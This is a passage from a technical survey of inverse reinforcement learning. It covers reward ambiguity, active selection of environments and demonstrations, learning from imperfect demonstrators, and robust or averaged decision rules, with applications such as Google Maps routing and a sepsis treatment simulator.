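The algorithm produces a reward scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. It removes all the ambiguity except what Amin and Singh call representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. This consists of the choice of units, an added constant, and the possibility that the agent's reward is zero everywhere.

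Few researchers can send an agent from any state to any other. For a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does there. If the best strategy needs $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes close to the same result when the number of environments is $n$ times a logarithmic factor.

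They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes in which one cell earned 10, five earned 1 and the rest earned nothing. The researcher could move walls and saw the agent's whole policy each time. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. With only a single maze, the smallest error across 100 mazes and ten penalty weights was above 5.

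### Asking where the candidates disagree

Active inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to demonstrations, which take up a person's time. In most earlier methods, the person is asked what they would do in a particular state of a single environment. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) instead ask for whole trajectories in the scenarios expected to be most informative, in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed for a good policy and shows that an earlier rule for choosing trajectories can completely prevent learning.

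Asking the demonstrator what to do in new states, such as the room at the fork, helps fill gaps in coverage. But potential shaping doesn't change the optimal behavior from any starting state, so resolving the ambiguity it causes requires demonstrations in an environment with different transitions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment $T$ in which the current beliefs about the reward would do worst:

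$$\max_T\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

The average is over candidate rewards $R$, weighted by their posterior probability. The difference in brackets is the loss from following policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward. If the same behaviour is optimal under all the candidates in an environment, the loss is zero and there is no reason to ask for a demonstration there, even if the candidates differ greatly in other ways.

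Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how sensitive a softmax agent's behaviour is to each change in the reward weights. Let the matrix $H_T$ hold these sensitivities for environment $T$, and let $H$ be their sum over the demonstrations so far. The next demonstration comes from the environment with the largest value of

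$$\max_u\frac{u^\top H_T\,u}{u^\top H\,u}$$

where $u$ is a direction in which the weights could change. A large ratio means that behaviour in $T$ depends strongly on something the demonstrations have barely tested. Because the sensitivities depend on the unknown reward, the method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate.

After this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments there are. For an environment outside this set, part of the loss may never fall, because it comes from aspects of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

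In one test, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten random environments, then applied what they learned to 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, all pairs of environments differ by a similar amount.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
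| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In evenly varied sets, using several environments mattered far more than choosing carefully among them. The reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy in both columns, so inferring a reward had no advantage in these tests without varied demonstrations. The active rule also did best without the warm-up that its guarantee depends on.

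With 100 mazes to choose from, the active rule without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes where the agent could not reach the goal. A softmax agent wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the cells it can reach are all equally good. This inference relies heavily on the softmax model, since a real person might search for an exit or give up. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid these mazes, because no policy does much worse in them than the best one.

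A teacher who already knows the reward can instead choose the environments and feedback that the learner receives. Larian and colleagues select environments that together expose every available constraint on the reward, then select feedback within them. In small grids, rewards taught this way led to no loss in unseen layouts, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial losses. With demonstrations, their method used an average of 4.3 environments and random teaching used 5.2, so the advantage came from the choice of environments rather than their number.

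### Several imperfect demonstrators

Variety can also come from the demonstrators. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several people who all act in the same environment and all fall short of the best policy. The researcher declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much demonstrator $k$ loses, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy

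$$\max_\pi J^\pi(r)-J^{\pi_k}(r)\le\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for every } k$$

where $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. To avoid checking every policy, they introduce an unknown number $v(s)$ for each state and require $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')]$ for every action. Any such $v$ is at least as high as the best achievable value. It is then enough that the average of $v$ over the starting states exceeds the demonstrator's total by no more than $\epsilon_k$. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so standard linear programming can handle them.

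A poor demonstrator can provide a lower bound on a reward when an optimal one provides only an upper bound. At the fork, the optimal demonstrator goes left, which shows only that $x\le1.11$. Suppose a second person goes right and collects the reward, and the researcher knows that this choice loses at most 0.5. Then $1-0.9x\le0.5$, so $x$ is at least 0.56. If the researcher wrongly assumes the loss is at most 0.05, the lower bound becomes 1.06, which excludes the true reward if $x$ is 0.6.

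Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a newcomer will narrow the set. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, and measure totals as a discounted average per step. Let $n$ be the number of state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ the share of discounted time the newcomer spends outside them. The set shrinks if the newcomer's limit is below $\alpha/n$, because a reward of $1/n$ on each of those $n$ pairs makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but makes the newcomer lose exactly $\alpha/n$. With 50 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends 20 per cent of discounted time elsewhere, the condition holds if the limit is below 0.004. A newcomer with a higher limit may still narrow the set.

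They also prove two results about recovering rewards under which the best policy is optimal. One applies if some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as an optimal agent would, and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. The other doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every reward that makes the best policy look clearly bad, some demonstrator's constraint must rule that reward out. The declared limits must also be nearly exact, because a loose constraint rules out very little.

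Kim and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the best policy's loss under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever most demonstrators do, including their shared mistakes.

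In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their examples to score answers. It scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75 per cent after learning from all five.

Neither test changed the environment. No number of such demonstrators would rule out potential shaping, because shaping leaves each person's loss the same. A constant reward also satisfies every constraint, so Kim and colleagues add a rule that selects a reward giving the demonstrators a much higher total than a policy known to be poor.

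### What varied conditions require

Active methods are most useful where changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics laboratory, where researchers can change an object's position, weight or friction, and a driving simulator, where they can change the road conditions. Each extra environment adds computation, because the researcher must solve a planning problem in each one.

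The demonstrator must understand the new conditions too. On the first morning of roadworks, a driver may take the usual route without knowing about the delay, and a researcher who assumes the driver knew will wrongly infer a preference for that route. The reward must also stay the same, which is doubtful if the change is large enough to alter what people want as well as what they can do.

Discount factors are harder to vary than roads because a researcher can't set how patient a person is. The theorem about two discount factors therefore requires two people who want the same things but differ in patience, and the researcher must already know both discount factors.

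When researchers can't run experiments, they may be able to use changes that happen on their own. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent as it adapts to an environment that changes over time, as environments often do in economics and finance. But these changes may be too small, or may not separate the rewards that matter. Denmark hardly varied its car tax, and a researcher working from Harold Zurcher's old records can't observe what he would have done if only reconditioned engines had been available.

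## How should a system act when several rewards still fit?

Sometimes a system can't get more demonstrations and has to act even though several rewards still fit the ones it has. It can safely use any of these rewards for some purposes, but for others it needs a rule that takes all of them into account.

### When any fitting reward will do

Google Maps can recommend routes without identifying which of the rewards that fit drivers' choices is the true one. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model with 200 million states, in which each state is a road segment and each action a turn. Worldwide, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the driver's route rose from 42.8 per cent with travel times and hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent with the learned reward. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6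 per cent. In August 2026 Rawat and Rust still called this the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

According to a footnote in the Google paper, many rewards produce the same routes. Potential shaping does no harm here, because the model has no discounting and scores each move from one segment to the next. Shaping therefore adds the destination's potential minus the origin's to every route between two places. This leaves the ranking of those routes unchanged, even if no recorded trip connects the two places or a road closes.

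The learned rewards are less reliable as a description of what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large positive correction. The correction improves the recommendations, but it reflects an error in the map rather than a preference among drivers. Rewards learned in one region also predicted routes less well in other regions, which the researchers attribute to local preferences.

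### Predictions on which every fitting reward agrees

Economists usually want to predict how people will respond to a change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which changes lead to the same predicted behaviour under every reward that fits. They assume the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of the agent's hidden terms.

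| Change | Do all fitting rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the same states remaining | Yes |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions, which the researcher can check in the data |
| Giving one group of people another group's rewards | No, except in special cases |
| Changing where actions lead | Generally no |

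Van der Laan and colleagues show that choice probabilities determine the difference in value between any two policies. The first two rows fit this result because a known payment or a ban changes those differences in a known way.

The effect of a percentage change is harder to predict than that of a fixed payment, because it depends on the cost the researcher has assumed. In the earlier bus engine example, replacing a worn engine really costs 2, but the researcher has assumed that it costs nothing. If the city pays the company 1 for each worn engine it replaces, both sets of rewards predict that the share of worn engines replaced each month will rise from 10 to 21 per cent. If the city instead refunds half the cost, the company again receives 1, but the researcher's model predicts no response because half of the assumed cost is zero.

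Kalouptsidi and colleagues find similar failures in a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market. A researcher who sets the fixed costs of staying in business to zero will overestimate profits, and then needs inflated entry costs and scrap values to explain the firms' choices. The model fits those choices perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a government subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, because entering and leaving repeatedly now looks profitable. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can reverse the predicted direction of the subsidy's effect.

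The second example uses real data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero, but farmland resale prices contradicted this. Correcting the assumption doesn't change the predicted long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but it reverses the direction of the predicted response to an increase in replanting costs, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

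A correct assumption about the form of the reward can make some of the other predictions reliable. In many published studies, researchers predict what would happen if market conditions became more volatile, which changes the transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of these predictions are the same under every reward that still fits, provided the study's formula for the reward is right. Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour, because rewards that fit the data and predict the same behaviour may still give different answers for how much better off people will be.

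If the rewards that fit the demonstrations give different predictions, the researcher can report the range of those predictions. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows that when the outcome is a single number, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, the possible values form an interval. The paper also gives a way to compute the ends of that interval.

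### Three rules, three answers

When a range of rewards fits the demonstrations, an agent needs a rule for choosing an action. Suppose it starts in the room from the fork example, where it can collect an unknown reward $x$ or leave with 0. The demonstrations show only that $x\le1.11$, so the researcher has to supply a lower limit. The loss in the last row is how much less the agent earns than it would if it knew $x$.

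| Rule | $x$ between −1 and 1.11 | $x$ between −10 and 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward, all values equally likely | Collect | Leave |
| Highest guaranteed reward | Leave | Leave |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Collect with probability 0.53 | Collect with probability 0.10 |

The last rule randomises to balance two possible regrets. With the wider range, always collecting could lose 10 and always leaving could lose 1.11, while collecting a tenth of the time loses about 1 on average at either extreme. Two of the three rules give different answers in the two columns, although the demonstrations are the same in both. Their answers depend on the lower limit, which is an assumption added to the demonstrations, like the priors and penalties in earlier sections.

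### Averaging over the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a researcher who knows nothing beyond the demonstrations and must choose a policy for a new environment. They minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit:

$$\min_{\pi}\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\Big]dr$$

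Here $J^\pi(r)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in the new environment under candidate reward $r$, and $w(r)$ is the weight on that candidate. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is linear in $r$, so the solution is the best policy for the weighted average of the candidate rewards.

The obvious choice is to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is less neutral than it looks, because it makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead put limits on the value of each state and on the loss from each action, chosen so that every policy has an equal share of the candidates. The average, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, it is equivalent to

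$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ was visited and } a \text{ is the demonstrated action}\\0&\text{if } s \text{ was visited and } a \text{ is another action}\\1/|A|&\text{if } s \text{ was never visited}\end{cases}$$

For a softmax demonstrator who can reach every state, the average of the rewards that still fit is the log-policy reward, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For each candidate reward that makes a state valuable, another makes it equally bad, so these values cancel in the average.

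Averaging therefore does not help in the two-state world. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for "switch" in state 1 and 1 for "stay" in state 2. After the buttons' effects are exchanged in state 1, an agent there has no reason to leave, because it can press "switch" forever and collect 1 each time, though it earns nothing under the true reward. In the room at the fork, the centroid makes collecting and leaving equally good.

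Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the demonstrator's own reward if the model of the demonstrator is right. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the algorithm recovers the centroid without error once the data include every state the demonstrator visits.

The simulations used 10-by-10 grids in which the new environment reversed the effect of each arrow button. The resulting policies closely resembled ones designed to replay the demonstrator's actions. The paper shows the policies as pictures and doesn't score them against a true reward, so it is unclear whether the demonstrator would have wanted the actions replayed. The method also works only for problems small enough that every state can be listed.

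### Guarding against the worst candidate

An average can hide a candidate under which the chosen action would be a disaster. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the output $x$ whose loss is smallest under the least favourable reward:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathcal L(r,x)$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains every reward that fits all the evidence, which may include demonstrations and comparisons. The output can be a policy, a prediction or a reward, and the loss $\mathcal L$ depends on how the researcher will use the output. The researcher chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss over $\mathcal R$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal R$, the actual loss can't exceed this minimum. Lazzati and Metelli call the minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task, and the researcher can calculate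 it before deploying anything.

An agent that copies a demonstrator in the same environment may lose nothing by not knowing which reward is correct. If it visits each state and action as often as the demonstrator does, it earns the same total as the demonstrator under every possible reward.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences possible under the rewards that fit the evidence and returns the midpoint. In the test, a simulated person called Alice assigned values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred steering right to steering left. Six pieces of evidence left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily could have given an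 error of up to 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which way Alice preferred to steer.

Rob-ReL comes close to the best possible guarantee with an amount of data that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires a reward that satisfies every constraint with some slack, so the researcher must allow each demonstrator to be slightly suboptimal. Choosing a whole policy for a new environment is harder. Lazzati and Metelli note in the centroid paper that this worst-case problem is generally hard to solve computationally, and that the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy if the rewards are unbounded.

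### Training a policy against many rewards

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks to apply the smallest-worst-case-loss rule to larger problems. Their method, PAGAR, keeps every reward under which the demonstrator is close enough to the best policy, and alternates between three kinds of update:

1. An "antagonist" policy learns to maximise the current reward, to show how much is achievable.
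2. A "protagonist" policy, the one the researcher will use, also learns to do well under the current reward.
3. The reward changes to widen the gap between them, with a penalty if it stops fitting the demonstrations.

Zhou and Li divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and call a reward task-aligned if it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. They prove that the protagonist will be acceptable if, among other conditions, the candidates include a task-aligned reward and some policy close to the demonstrations does fairly well under every candidate. They expect this to hold more often in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. The researcher can't verify these conditions without knowing the task, so Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set of candidates and adjusting its size based on the results.

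They tested transfer by taking ten demonstrations from one maze and training policies in three others with different layouts. PAGAR outperformed the imitation methods GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn. In an unchanged environment, the gains were more mixed. Adding PAGAR to an existing method called RECOIL raised the average score on three of four simulated robots, from 106.9 to 111.2, from 80.8 to 92.9, and from 113.3 to 121. The score on the fourth stayed at 108.4. Each figure is an average of only four runs.

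### A written reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies when a person writes the reward by hand. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it works there, so it is good evidence about what the designer wants in those environments but poor evidence about anything they do not contain.

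The method assumes that a designer with true reward $r$ is more likely to write $\tilde r$ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,J^{\tilde\pi}(r)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that an agent maximising $\tilde r$ would follow during training, and $\beta$ measures how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over true rewards, and the agent uses samples from it to plan cautiously.

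In the main experiment, the designer wrote a reward for maps with grass, dirt and a target, and the agent later faced maps that also contained lava. Agents that optimized the reward as written often crossed the lava. Agents that used inverse reward design mostly went around it, although they had no information that lava was bad.

A system needs both the posterior and cautious planning to avoid states whose reward is uncertain. Suppose each step on dirt gives a reward of −1, and the posterior allows any reward between −10 and 10 for a patch of lava, with an average of zero. A direct route crosses five squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses ten of dirt. The direct route has the better average total, −5 against −10. In the worst case, though, the direct route's total is −15, so a cautious agent takes the detour.

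### When caution stops the agent

The agent would avoid a patch of flowers for the same reason. If every route to the target crosses something new, it may not move at all. If there is no detour and the target is worth 12, crossing the lava could leave the agent with $12-15=-3$, so an agent that maximises its guaranteed reward stays where it is. Lazzati and Metelli make this objection to worst-case methods generally, which is why they prefer averages when the researcher knows nothing else. Standing still can also be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

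One reply is to count missed opportunities as losses. If the lava is worth 10, staying put forgoes 17, whereas crossing can lose at most 3 compared with staying. An agent that minimises its worst-case loss therefore crosses 85 per cent of the time. This makes the agent more useful, but it may be the wrong choice where the possible harm is irreversible.

Another response is to exclude implausible rewards. If the researcher can establish that lava is no worse than −6, the agent is sure to gain at least 1 by crossing. Zhou and Li also limit their candidates, because no policy does well under every conceivable reward. But the limit has to come from real knowledge, because a designer who excludes severe penalties just to get the agent moving removes the protection that caution was meant to provide.

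The agent can also ask for help. If the guaranteed loss is too large for the task, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more feedback is available. In the example, a single question about lava would resolve the ambiguity. Asking works less well if the agent constantly meets new things or has to decide before anyone can answer.

### Transferring one chosen reward

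Many researchers will still pick a single reward and use it in the new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to do this with as little statistical error as possible. They select the reward with an anchor, as econometricians do, and assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax model.

The usual procedure has two stages: estimate the anchored reward from the demonstrations, then plan with it in the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward carries directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both stages together. Their method is called "minimax" because it chooses one group of functions to minimize the error in the equations and another to maximize it, not because it searches for the worst reward. Near the exact solution, small errors in fitting the first stage's equations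 cancel out of the second's, but errors in the estimated transitions remain.

They tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The demonstrations came from 2,500 episodes, and another 25,000 showed how patients respond in the altered environment. In the table, $\sigma$ is the noise in the new policy's choices relative to the demonstrator's.

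| | $\sigma=0.05$ | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squared error in state values, two stages | 83.4 | 72.8 | 22.6 |
| Squared error in state values, joint method | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Loss from the learned policy, two stages | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Loss from the learned policy, joint method | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

The joint method estimated the values far more accurately, but it reduced the policy's loss by only 1 to 4 per cent. It is therefore much more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing treatments.

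Both methods target the same anchored reward, which here depends on fixing the reward for giving no treatment. Neither method can correct that value if it is wrong. Hao and colleagues say explicitly that they study what happens after someone has chosen a reward, and do not try to resolve the ambiguity itself.
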